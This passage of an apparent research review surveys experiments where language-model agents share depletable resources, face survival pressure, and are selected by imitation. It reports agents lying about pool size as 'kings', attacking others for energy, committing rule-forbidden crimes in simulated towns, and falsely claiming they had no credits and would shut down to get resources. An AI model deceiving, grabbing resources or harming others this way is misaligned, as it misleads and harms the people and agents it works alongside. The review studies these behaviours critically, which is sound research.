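Studies from 2026 use newer models, but most of them also change the game. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, introduced SovSim, in which four agents draw on a pool worth 120 dollars that doubles after each harvest and pays the agents partly for what they leave in it. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran GovSim without discussion. The figures below are for agents with equal power and no special help:

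| Study | Models | Game | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* | eight, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini | GovSim lake, each agent needs 7 units a round | 72.5% of runs reach round 12 |
| Borah | GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B | SovSim, no discussion | 100% of runs reach round 12 |
| Borah | o4-mini | SovSim, no discussion | 40% of runs reach round 12 |
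| Yuan and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GovSim, no discussion | resource lasts 27% of the 12 rounds on average |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, Grok-4.3 | energy reserve, scarcest setting | reserve practically empty in 29 of 30 runs |

Newer models do not reliably preserve a commons, and the rules matter at least as much as the model. GPT-4o-mini emptied the GovSim lake in the first month of every standard run by Curvo and colleagues, yet it preserved Borah's pool in every run with equal agents. One likely reason is that Borah's game rewards agents for what remains in the pool, while agents in GovSim earn nothing from fish until someone catches them. Several of the models in the table are the small versions of their families, so the collapses in their runs are weak evidence about the largest models of 2026.

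Yuan and colleagues kept the model and the rules constant and changed only the reasoning steps each agent had to follow. When agents looked at the situation and chose the most useful action, the resource lasted about three rounds. When they first had to predict what the others would do, it lasted between two rounds and just under six, depending on the method, which was still less than half of the run. Yuan and colleagues explain that an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first.

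The resource lasted about ten rounds when the agents had to ask two other questions: whether their work overlapped, and whether what one of them took was lost to the rest. If so, they had to divide the resource into shares. Without the first question, the resource lasted about seven rounds, and the agents tended to divide the entire stock instead of only the part that would grow back. Dividing a full lake into five equal shares of 20 tons may be fair and well coordinated, but it empties the lake at once.

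### Comparison with a planner and with selfish optimisers

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether self-interest is enough to explain depletion. As described earlier, their agents drew on a shared energy reserve and drained it once demand exceeded the reserve's peak regrowth. Each agent had instructions to keep its own electricity supply going throughout the run. The agents could not communicate and did not know how long the run would last.

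Restraint would have required only a small cut in each agent's energy use. In the scarcest setting, demand exceeded the reserve's peak regrowth by 1.83 kilowatt-hours a round. Ignoring wear on the reserve, the four agents could have closed this gap by switching off enough flexible demand to save 0.46 kilowatt-hours each, less than 5% of what each used at night.

The researchers calculated what two kinds of optimiser would do under the same rules. A social planner chooses one policy for all four agents to give the group the best service over time. Under open access, each agent chooses the policy that is best for itself, given what the others do. Both apply a discount factor γ to later rounds, as the reinforcement learners did. Future service counts half as much as present service after about 14 rounds at γ = 0.95 and about 7 rounds at γ = 0.90.

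They measured depletion as the average shortfall below half of capacity, the level at which the reserve regrows fastest. A value of 0 means that the reserve never closed a round below that level, and 1 would mean that it was always empty:

| | Demand 10% above peak regrowth | Demand 20% above peak regrowth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.24 | 0.46 |
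| Grok-4.3 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Open access, γ = 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Open access, γ = 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Social planner, γ = 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

In these calculations, selfish agents preserve the reserve if they are patient enough, because they will need it themselves later. The language models behaved more like impatient optimisers. Self-interest alone therefore does not explain the depletion, although the benchmarks are approximate and consider only agents that follow one fixed policy.

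The resemblance does not show how the models reached their decisions. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out that limited planning, a poor grasp of renewal and failed coordination could each produce the same decline. The agents also saw only the current state of the reserve, with no record of earlier rounds. Payne and colleagues' foragers, when they had no memory, likewise failed to notice that their stock was falling.

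At the higher level of scarcity, longer reasoning reduced Gemini's shortfall from 0.46 to 0.10 but did not improve results for the other two models, GPT and Grok. The same decline may therefore have different causes in different models.

### Rules that the agents write themselves

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* tests GovSim-SelfGovern, a system in which agents can turn an agreement into a binding law. A law is a short computer program that can limit catches, impose fines, move money to or from a common treasury, or remove a member. Software tests each proposal and shows the voters a preview of its effects. If a majority approves the proposal, it runs every round from then on.

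Each of the five agents needs 7 units a round, or 35 in total. A run counts as a success if it reaches round 12 and nobody has starved, even if the agents have voted members out. There were 40 runs in each condition, five for each of eight models:

| Capacity the lake ends with | Units it can yield per round | Success without laws | Success with laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
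| 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 56 | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the richest lake could be due to chance, because it is no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons (p = 0.21). When the lake could not feed everyone, laws made almost no difference. The agents did propose ways to reduce demand, but they voted against them:

| Type of proposal | Share of all proposals | Share that passed |
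| --- | --- | --- |
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare payments | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the member named in the preview | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal that would take effect only later | 4.5% | 7.1% |

To find out why the last two differ, the study had the models vote again on versions of one law with small changes. When the preview named a member who would have to leave at once, 8% voted for the law. When the removal would come later and the preview named nobody, 55% did. Two thirds of the voters who read a summary of the delayed version mentioned the removal when explaining their vote, so most of them had noticed it.

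Delay makes the problem worse. While the lake still holds its full stock of 56, the group has to lose only one member. Once the stock has fallen to 40, the lake can yield 20 units without shrinking further, which feeds only two members. In the harshest setting, 118 bills had previews that named members. Of these, 91 would have removed at least two members at once, and only one of those passed. All seven runs in which the first removal came in the first three rounds succeeded, compared with one of six in which it came in the second half of the run. But groups that act early may be in better shape to begin with.

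Voting was not the only obstacle in the harshest setting. When a single agent could enact laws without a vote, every removal bill passed, but only 15% of runs succeeded. Extended reasoning raised the success rate to 27.5%, but every successful group ended with fewer than five members. Starting the treasury with 100 units gave the same success rate, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. The lake falls short by at most 7 units a round, so the 100 units can cover the gap for 14 rounds if the group keeps the lake in good condition and passes a law to share out the treasury.

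Small changes in the prompt's wording also changed how the agents voted. In the harshest setting, 34% of agents voted for a law that would remove them. This rose to 91% when the prompt included a note about duty to the community, and fell to 2.5% when it instead included an instruction to act in their own interest.

### One agent with power over the pool

Borah studied what happens when one agent can take more than the others. In the symmetric version of SovSim, each of four agents can take up to 30 dollars a round, and all choose at the same time. In the "boss" version, one agent chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chooses last but can take everything that is left. In the final version, the king can lie to the others about the size of the pool before they choose. The table gives the share of runs in which the pool lasted 12 rounds, for six of the eleven models:

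| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who can lie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even a selfish king would do best to wait until the last round before taking everything. Each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves in the pool. Suppose the other three agents take 15 dollars each from a full pool of 120, leaving 75. A king who also takes 15 earns 5 + 15 = 20 dollars, and the remaining 60 double to refill the pool. A king who takes all 75 earns 25 dollars but empties the pool, so it gains 5 dollars now and gives up 20 in every later round. In surviving runs, the kings played by GPT-4o and o3 came close to the best strategy,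 taking little early on and a large share at the end. GPT-4o-mini took 96% of what was left in the first round and destroyed the pool.

An inability to calculate doesn't explain why the agents deplete the resource. In separate tests, GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount every time, and all six models correctly identified in more than 90% of cases that sustainable harvesting yields more over several rounds. o4-mini detected every false announcement by a king, yet its pools collapsed after about one round when the king could lie. Detecting the lie does little to help the other agents because they can't stop the king.

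Each model plays both the king and the subjects, so the collapses result from the behaviour of one copy in four. The pool lasted for less time with models whose dominant agent took a larger share. That correlation is partly built in, since a king who takes everything ends the game. Comparing the columns is more informative, because the same model that preserves the pool as one of four equals destroys it as king.

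### Forecasting, coordination or motive

Two changes to the game could distinguish between these explanations. The first is to give one agent the whole lake and score it on its total catch over the year. It has no other agents to distrust or coordinate with, so if it still empties the lake, it has failed to forecast or to act on its forecast. The second is to take an agent that can manage a lake alone and have five copies share one without talking, with each told to maximise the group's catch. If they preserve the lake while five self-interested copies drain it, self-interest explains the depletion, but if they also drain it, they cannot coordinate.

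Some existing evidence comes close to these tests. Poor forecasting probably explains much of the failure in 2024, since models often chose too large a harvest even outside the group, and many succeeded once they were told the limit. But GPT-4o-mini, one of the models that succeeded with this help, found a sustainable amount in Borah's test questions without being told the limit. It may be able to work out the limit when a question asks for it but not consider it when choosing a catch. The two games differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

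The evidence for coordination problems is also good. Discussion reduced overuse, and Yuan and colleagues extended survival from three rounds to ten by adding only a common procedure for dividing the resource. The procedure also drew attention to the agents' competition for the same stock, so it may have improved their forecasts too.

The effect of motive is clearest when agents have to give something up for the group. One sentence reversed how agents voted on their own removal, although the lake and the law stayed the same. The case that motive matters for harvesting is weaker, because the energy study found that a selfish but patient agent would have preserved the reserve, and the greedy kings in SovSim lost money through their own greed.

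### Whether the models already know the puzzle

A model might also succeed by recalling the answer from its training data. Piatti and colleagues published GovSim and its code in 2024, and the tragedy of the commons is a textbook subject. The training data of later models may therefore include the answer that five fishermen should take 10 tons each. DeepSeek-V3 caught 119.4 tons per agent in the replication, almost exactly the maximum, but that result alone cannot show whether it calculated the answer or recalled it.

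Performance depends on how familiar the story is. In the simplest condition of Yuan and colleagues, the fishery lasted 47% of the 12 rounds, the pasture 21% and the river 12%, although the arithmetic is the same in all three. Memory of GovSim cannot fully explain this, because Piatti and colleagues had already found that models did best with the fishery before anyone could have trained on their results. They suggest that fish are easier because the agent has to track only one quantity, instead of both sheep and grass. The trash version is also evidence against memory as the explanation, since models that failed with the well-known fishery succeeded with a new story.

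Changing the growth rate would be a more direct test, because an agent that understands the rule should catch less when the fish grow more slowly and more when they grow faster. If the remaining fish grew by half each month instead of doubling, five agents could safely take only about 6.7 tons each. A group that kept taking 10 tons each, the safe catch under doubling, would reduce the stock from 100 tons to 75, then to 37.5, and empty the lake in the third month. If the fish tripled, the safe catch would be about 13.3 tons each, and a group that stayed at 10 would forgo a quarter of it.

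## Language-model agents that can run out of energy

In the standard version of GovSim, an agent that catches too few fish only earns less. In other experiments, each language-model agent has its own store of energy and dies or stops running when it runs out. No agent inherits a strategy in the four experiments below, so these experiments show how language models respond to this survival pressure, not what selection would favour.

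### Energy on a grid

Sugarscape is a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for resources on a grid. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models in a similar world of 30 × 30 cells. An agent uses 2 units of energy to take a step and 1 to stand still. An energy source gives 50 units and then disappears, and new sources appear over time. Agents can also share energy, kill a nearby agent to take its energy, or use 150 units to reproduce. The prompt includes a description of these options and a warning that agents without energy die, but no instruction to survive or multiply.

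To study abundance, the researchers switched off sharing and attacks. They used only GPT-4o-mini because unlimited population growth made the runs expensive. The population grew exponentially for 200 steps with few deaths. Most agents reproduced when they had close to 150 units of energy, while a substantial minority saved more first.

These differences were probably not inherited. All the agents ran the same model with the same instructions, and Masumori and Ikegami describe no inherited trait.

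In longer runs with a limit of 60 agents, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1-mini agents shared little and kept trying to reproduce. Once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit, the GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stayed where they were. More energy was of little use to them when they could not reproduce, so staying put isn't necessarily a sign of restraint.

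The scarcity test placed two agents side by side with 20 units each and no energy sources. Each could stand still for about 20 steps, and killing the other would add at most another 20. In half of the trials, the prompt also contained the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game." The published percentages correspond to six trials per condition:

| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with sharing | With an attack, "game" prompt | With sharing, "game" prompt |
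| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as evidence of a survival instinct that some models absorbed from human writing, and say larger models are more aggressive. The table gives little support for a link between size and aggression, since GPT-4.1 never attacked and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro under the default prompt. The effect of the "game" sentence on GPT-4o is also uncertain. If the wording made no difference, a gap as large as five attacks versus one would arise about 8% of the time.

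In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch a treasure that lay behind a lethal poison zone. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had attacked in half of the scarcity trials, obeyed every time. GPT-4.1-mini, which had never attacked, obeyed in only a third of the trials, although it always fetched the treasure when the path was safe. A model's willingness to kill for energy therefore did not predict whether it would avoid its own death, which makes it less plausible that a single survival instinct explains both behaviours.

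### Paying for every token

Language models generate text in short pieces called tokens, and each token costs computing power. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, made agents pay this cost from the energy that keeps them running:

energy cost = 0.015 × tokens generated × √(model size)

To generate 5,000 tokens, a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) uses 150 units of energy, and one with 9 billion uses 225. Agents earn energy by answering exam questions, which are worth 200, 500 or 800 units depending on difficulty. If several agents solve the same question, they split the reward. An agent whose energy reaches zero stops running unless another agent donates some.

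Five agents, each using a different model, lived together for up to 30 rounds with 12 questions a round. In one condition, the prompt told each agent to maximise its own energy, and in the other, to maximise the group's total. The results are averages over five runs. A return of 1 means that an agent earned as much from questions as it spent:

| Model | Size | Rounds active, own goal | Rounds active, group goal | Return, own goal | Return, group goal |
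| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma4-E4B | 4 | 30.0 | 23.8 | 1.39 | 0.71 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 4 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 1.13 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | 30.0 | 28.8 | 1.42 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 14.0 | 19.2 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The small models did better partly because their tokens were cheaper. When Hansen and colleagues charged every model the same low price, no agent ran out of energy under either goal. But the larger models also wrote more. Dividing each agent's energy use by the price it paid shows roughly how many tokens it generated per round when it pursued its own goal:

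| Model | Tokens per round, price rises with size | Tokens per round, same low price for all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma4-E4B | 4,200 | 4,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 3,500 | 3,700 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4,700 | 4,700 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7,800 | 7,600 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10,000 | 10,200 |

Qwen3.5-9B used three times as much energy per token in the first case as in the second, but wrote almost as much. The prompt included the energy used per token, but none of the agents appears to have written much less because of it. The small models apparently survived because they wrote less to begin with and used less energy per token.

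Under the group goal, agents began to donate energy, mostly to the two larger models after they had run out. Gemma4-E4B used 29% of its actions to donate and ran out itself in two of the five runs. These donations probably worked against the goal, because Qwen3.5-9B regained only about 36 units of energy for every 100 it used, so keeping it running reduced the group's total. Cooperation kept the larger models active for longer, but no agent still gained as much energy as it used.

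Hansen and colleagues also halved the number of questions to six per round. When each agent's goal was its own energy, the three small models still stayed active for all 30 rounds, while the larger two lasted about 9 and 7 rounds. This scarcity was mild, because there was still at least one question for each of the five agents. The six questions were worth 3,000 units in total, more than the roughly 1,150 units a round that the five agents together used when active in the main experiment.

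Open aggression was rare. Agents could give up 10 units to make a question worthless to everyone, but only Qwen3-8B did so, four times in all and only under its own goal. Sabotage also used up the agent's action for the round, so the agent could not earn anything in that round.

The researchers found subtler signs of selfishness in the advice that agents gave each other before choosing their actions. Agents with individual goals more often recommended the same question to several others while avoiding it themselves, which would make the others split the reward. Some also asked for donations, although no agent with this kind of goal donated in the main experiment. The poor advice may have been strategic or just careless. The strategic reading would be more convincing with evidence that the advisers then took the questions they had steered others away from.

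Hansen and colleagues write that running out of energy mirrors selection under scarcity. But the survivors leave no copies of themselves.

### Does moderate pressure produce cooperation?

In psychology, the Yerkes-Dodson law holds that performance is best at medium arousal. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) claims to find a similar pattern in language models, with cooperation peaking at medium pressure. Sixteen agents, all running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gathered food, traded and fought on a 9 × 9 grid. Each agent used up food every turn and died if it didn't have enough.

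The map had eight food sites that each produced 3 units a turn, or 24 in total. Dividing 24 by the upkeep cost gives the number of agents the map could feed in the long run:

| Upkeep per turn | Agents the map could feed | Survivors | Turns played | Completed trades | Trades per 100 actions | Attacks per 100 actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 12 | 3 | 60 | 11 | 1.7 | 11.7 |
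| 2 (repeat) | 12 | 4 | 60 | 12 | 1.6 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 60 | 12 | 2.2 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 60 | 29 | 6.9 | 14.6 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 58 | 16 | 5.2 | 12.7 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 20 | 8 | 4.0 | 9.5 |

The number of trades peaked at an upkeep of 5, then fell, partly because agents died and the game ended sooner. At an upkeep of 7, agents completed 0.40 trades per turn, not far below the 0.48 at the peak. Trades per action still peaked at 5, though agents under the harshest pressure traded more than twice as often as those under the mildest. Total attacks fell from about 80 to 19, but their share of all actions changed little.

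Pasichnyk reports 22 runs, but only these six keep the number of food sites constant across the range of upkeep costs. All six used the same random seed, and a configuration error left no run at an upkeep of 3, so the peak depends on one run with 29 trades. Pasichnyk takes the similar results of the two runs at an upkeep of 2 as a sign of low variation. However, three runs of an earlier version of the simulation, with the same upkeep and number of food sites, produced 37, 4 and 0 trades. Although the versions may differ in other ways, a spread this wide makes a single high result weak evidence of a peak.

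The earlier version gives some support to the lower end of the curve, with no trades at an upkeep of 0 and three at an upkeep of 1. Its runs under extreme pressure also had fewer food sites, so they cannot show the effect of upkeep alone. Pasichnyk says that agents under extreme pressure only moved, but the five-turn run at an upkeep of 15 included four attacks and a trade.

Only one run allowed reproduction. Eight "providers" could propose to eight "choosers", and each child received the average of its parents' attributes, such as strength and speed, with small random changes. These attributes affect what an agent can do, and they could also influence what the model decides to do because the prompt lists them. However, children inherited no strategies, and three births in 40 turns are too few to show selection.

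The agents in this run never attacked each other, which Pasichnyk attributes to competition for mates. But the run also had a smaller map, fewer turns and new actions, including paid communication, and any of these changes could have contributed to the absence of attacks. Seven of the 19 agents still died.

### Emergence AI's five worlds

The company Emergence AI ran a much longer experiment, with ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, describe more than 40 locations and over 120 tools, including some for theft, arson and violence, which the rules forbade. Agents had to earn energy through their actions. They died if they ran out, or if the others voted to remove them. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth mixed all four. The crime counts come from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's announcement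 of May 2026:

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead after about 4 days | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, all dead within 7 days | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |

Towns with more crime did not always lose more agents. The Gemini town had the most crime and lost no agents, while the GPT-5-mini agents broke almost no rules and died because they did not do what was needed to get energy. All five towns began with the same resources and rules, so comparing them cannot show how scarcity affects agents. That would require running the same model with different amounts of energy available.

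Emergence AI ran each configuration several times and says the general outcome was consistent, but it published figures for only one representative run of each. The ten agents in a town influence each other, so each town counts as one observation, not ten. A single run is not enough to estimate how often a model's town would collapse, or to tell whether two models differ by more than runs of the same model do. Even if a town collapsed in all three of three runs, the true rate could be as low as about 29%. Akkil and colleagues therefore make no statistical claims about which model is better, and they note that they used the cheaper versions of each company's models.

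Akkil and colleagues count three crimes in 8,168 actions by the two Claude agents in the mixed town, while two Gemini agents committed 216 of the town's 237 crimes. That total is well below the 352 in the company's announcement. Desmarais reported for Euronews, in *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, that the Claude agents contributed to crime in the mixed town despite being peaceful in their own. With only three crimes counted, the claim that the other agents corrupted them also needs caution.

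Agents also used scarcity as a pretext for getting resources from others. In the Claude town, Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases in which an agent told others that it had no credits left and would shut down, although the records showed that it still had some. They found seven such cases in the mixed town, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town. Agents could therefore still take resources from each other by deception in a town without violence.

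No town gained a new agent. The survivors in the mixed town approved a newcomer and wrote it a welcome letter, but it never appeared. Without births or copying of successful agents, selection could not operate.

### Scarcity without a measured stock

These experiments show no consistent effect of scarcity on language models' behavior. Under extreme shortage, some models killed, one mostly shared, and others did neither. In the Energy Society, donations increased greatly after the agents' goal changed, while halving the number of questions produced no comparable shift. Pasichnyk's runs suggest that agents may trade more when food is short, but provide little evidence that shortage makes them more aggressive.

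Whether scarcity leads to restraint remains open, because none of the studies reports how much of a shared resource was left:

| Study | How the supply renews | What the researchers measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Masumori and Ikegami | new energy sources appear over time | population, attacks, sharing, reproduction |
| Hansen and colleagues | new questions every round, whatever agents did before | each agent's energy, survival, donations, choice of questions |
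| Pasichnyk | food sites produce a fixed amount each turn | trades, attacks, survivors, length of the game |
| Akkil and colleagues | agents earn energy through their actions | survivors, crimes, votes, distribution of credits |

Agents in the Energy Society can waste their own energy and compete for rewards, but they cannot deplete a shared resource, because answering every question today does not reduce the number available tomorrow. The food sites in Pasichnyk's arena also produce the same amount however heavily agents harvest them.

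The missing measurement matters most for the growing population of GPT-4o-mini agents. If ten new energy sources appeared on the grid every step, they would provide 500 units, enough for 500 agents standing still or 250 constantly moving, with none left for reproduction. Exponential growth over 200 steps could mean that the population was still far below this limit, or that it was using up energy left over from the start and was about to crash.

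## Selection among language-model agents

An agent that outlives its neighbours affects later generations only if something copies it. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, 512 simulated users do the copying by imitating peers whose AI assistants earn more. One of the three games the assistants play has a shared stock that can run out, so the study tests selection and depletion together.

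### Greed in groups of 4 and groups of 64

The language models wrote strategies in advance rather than choosing a harvest each round. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies per game under a "Collective" instruction, which used words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and 512 under a "Selfish" one, which used words such as "opportunistic". The model first described each strategy in plain language and then turned it into a short program. The program can respond to the stock and to how many other agents were restrained, but it cannot identify those agents or communicate with them.

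In each of 20 rounds, a program chooses between two harvests. With n agents, a stock S and a capacity K, the rules are:

restrained harvest = S / 2n

greedy harvest = S / n

stock left, S′ = S · (restrained share) / 2

next stock = S′ + 2S′(1 − S′/K)

A greedy agent therefore earns twice as much as a restrained one in any round, however low the stock is. If all agents are restrained, they leave half of a full stock, which grows back to K. If half the agents are greedy, the group leaves a quarter, which grows back to only 62.5% of K. If all agents are greedy in the same round, they leave nothing and the stock never recovers.

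If the share of restrained agents, c, stays constant, these rules imply that the stock settles at (3c − 2)/c² of its capacity. This is 86% if nine agents in ten are restrained and 44% if three in four are. If two thirds or fewer are restrained, the stock shrinks towards zero.

After four games, each user picks another at random and may copy that user's model and attitude, following the imitation formula described earlier with a selection strength of β = 1. The study scales payoffs from 0 to 1, so a user with a lead of 0.1 has a 52.5% chance of being copied, and even the largest possible lead gives only a 73% chance. A small bias can still add up over the 2,000 generations of a run. A user who switches draws a new program at random from those the copied model wrote under the copied attitude, so an unusually good program cannot spread by itself.

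The results below are averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. Welfare is the group's total payoff on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%):

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared stock | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |
| Public good | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
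| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |

In the public-good game, agents contribute to a pot that benefits everyone. In the collective-risk game, they receive a benefit only if at least half of them contribute. Selfish users dominated all three games in groups of 64.

The study attributes the better results in small groups to group selection, the between-group part of multilevel selection. Some groups of four consist entirely of Collective agents by chance, and they earn so much that others copy them. The resource rule also gives an agent in a small group a direct reason to hold back. Suppose that each agent is either restrained in all 20 rounds or greedy in all 20. The study sets the capacity at four units per agent, so a restrained agent takes 2 units from a full stock and a greedy one takes 4. In a group of four, the totals are:

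| Restrained agents among the other three | A restrained agent earns | A greedy agent earns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 40.0 | 46.1 |
| 2 | 23.1 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 0 | 3.1 | 4.0 |

If one other agent is already greedy, a second greedy agent destroys the stock and earns about half what it would have earned by holding back. When half the population is restrained and groups form at random, restrained agents earn 16.4 on average and greedy ones 13.3. Restrained agents earn more on average when they make up roughly 15% to 84% of the population.

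In a group of 64, one agent hardly affects the stock. If the other 63 are restrained, a restrained agent earns 40 and a greedy one about 79. If only 32 of the others are restrained, a restrained agent earns 6.7 and a greedy one 12.5. The greedy agent earns more in both cases, so imitation spreads greed until the stock collapses. The actual programs adapt to the stock, so these totals illustrate the incentives but do not predict the results.

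The calculation does not depend on a few users being lucky with their groups. When the researchers increased the number of games per generation from 4 to 16, which averages out much of that luck, the small groups still had 54% Collective users and 90% welfare.

The share of Collective users also does not reliably indicate the state of the stock. In groups of four, Gemini users made up 84% of the population, split almost equally between the two attitudes. Gemini's Selfish programs were more likely than other models' to start with restraint, and groups of four Gemini programs did well with any mixture of attitudes. When the researchers raised β to 4, the Collective share fell to 12%, but welfare rose to 94%. Selection had favoured Gemini, whose Selfish programs were restrained enough for a small group.

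That advantage did not carry over to large groups. When all 64 agents followed Gemini's Collective programs, they achieved only about half of the possible welfare, whereas Claude's and GPT's Collective programs did well at every group size. In the shared-stock game, when given the word "collective" itself, all three models wrote programs that were closer to their Selfish programs than to those they wrote for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial".

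### Selection within one group or across many

A group can be part of a large population or make up all of it. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) kept the group size at six and changed only the population size. Each player starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 of them to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the final pool is below 120 units, a fair share of 20 per player, all players lose the units they have kept with probability p. No stock regrows in this game, but one player's shortfall can cause the whole group to lose its savings.

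Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always contributed exactly 2 units a round. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the last. If a Qwen agent does this in a group with five Gemini agents, the pool reaches 118 units and misses the target. At p = 0.9, the Qwen agent can then expect to keep a tenth of its remaining 22 units, or 2.2, while each Gemini agent can expect to keep a tenth of 20, or 2.0. The Qwen agent does slightly better than the others in its group, although all six would have kept 20 units if it had contributed 2 units in the last round.

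If these six agents are the whole population, imitation favours Qwen. In a population of 30, users can also see Gemini agents from successful groups, which keep 20 units each. Huynh and colleagues measured the payoffs of five models in mixed groups and calculated which model imitation would favour:

- With six agents, selection gave the greatest weight to Qwen. At p = 0.9, groups reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if the model was chosen at random.
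- With 30 agents, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. The change from one winner to the other already occurred at seven or eight agents.
- At low risk, Qwen won in both populations.

This is consistent with the finding that restraint did worse in groups of 64. A larger group reduces each agent's effect on the shared outcome, whereas a larger population of small groups lets successful groups serve as examples. The shared-stock study drew its assistants from a population of 512 for both group sizes, so only each agent's effect on the shared outcome changed.

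Huynh and colleagues also cite *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (Celiktemel et al., 2026), in which the prompts themselves evolve. Cooperation collapsed when selection acted on individuals, while selection between groups kept the prompts prosocial.

### Contracts and mediators

Selection can also favour cooperation if a game's rules reward it more than defection. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public-goods game. The models consistently defected in the unmodified games. The researchers then added one of four mechanisms: playing repeatedly with the same partner, seeing a new partner's record, delegating the choice to a mediator, or signing a contract about payments.

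In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player cooperates, it earns 0 and the other earns 3. A defector thus always earns 1 more than it would by cooperating. A contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay it 2 reverses this:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperator earns, no contract | 2 | 0 |
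| Defector earns, no contract | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperator earns, with contract | 2 | 2 |
| Defector earns, with contract | 1 | 1 |

With the contract in force, a cooperator always earns 1 more than a defector, so imitation favours cooperators. A mediator can have a similar effect. It acts for players who delegate to it, cooperating if their partner also delegates and defecting if not. A player who would otherwise defect therefore loses nothing by delegating, and earns 2 instead of 1 when its partner also delegates.

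Tewolde and colleagues applied replicator dynamics to the payoffs that the models earned against one another. This selection significantly increased cooperation when the mechanisms were in place. Contracts and mediators worked best, while cooperation based on repeated play deteriorated sharply when partners changed. Most of the models' explanations referred at least partly to self-interest, which suggests that the mechanisms worked by changing what was profitable rather than by making the models more generous.

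The results differ from those of the shared-stock study for several reasons. CoopEval's games involve two or three players rather than up to 64, and the players in the shared-stock game had no contracts, mediators or individual records. CoopEval also has no stock that defectors can exhaust. A society that starts with many defectors can still become cooperative later, because the payoffs for cooperating do not fall in the meantime. In a commons, the same society may empty the stock before restraint spreads.

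In principle, a contract could work for a shared stock. A greedy agent in the shared-stock game takes S/2n more than a restrained one each round, so a fine larger than that would remove its advantage in a group of any size. But someone would have to measure each agent's harvest and collect the fine, and the greediest agents would lose the most by signing.

### Copying successful neighbours and voting on norms

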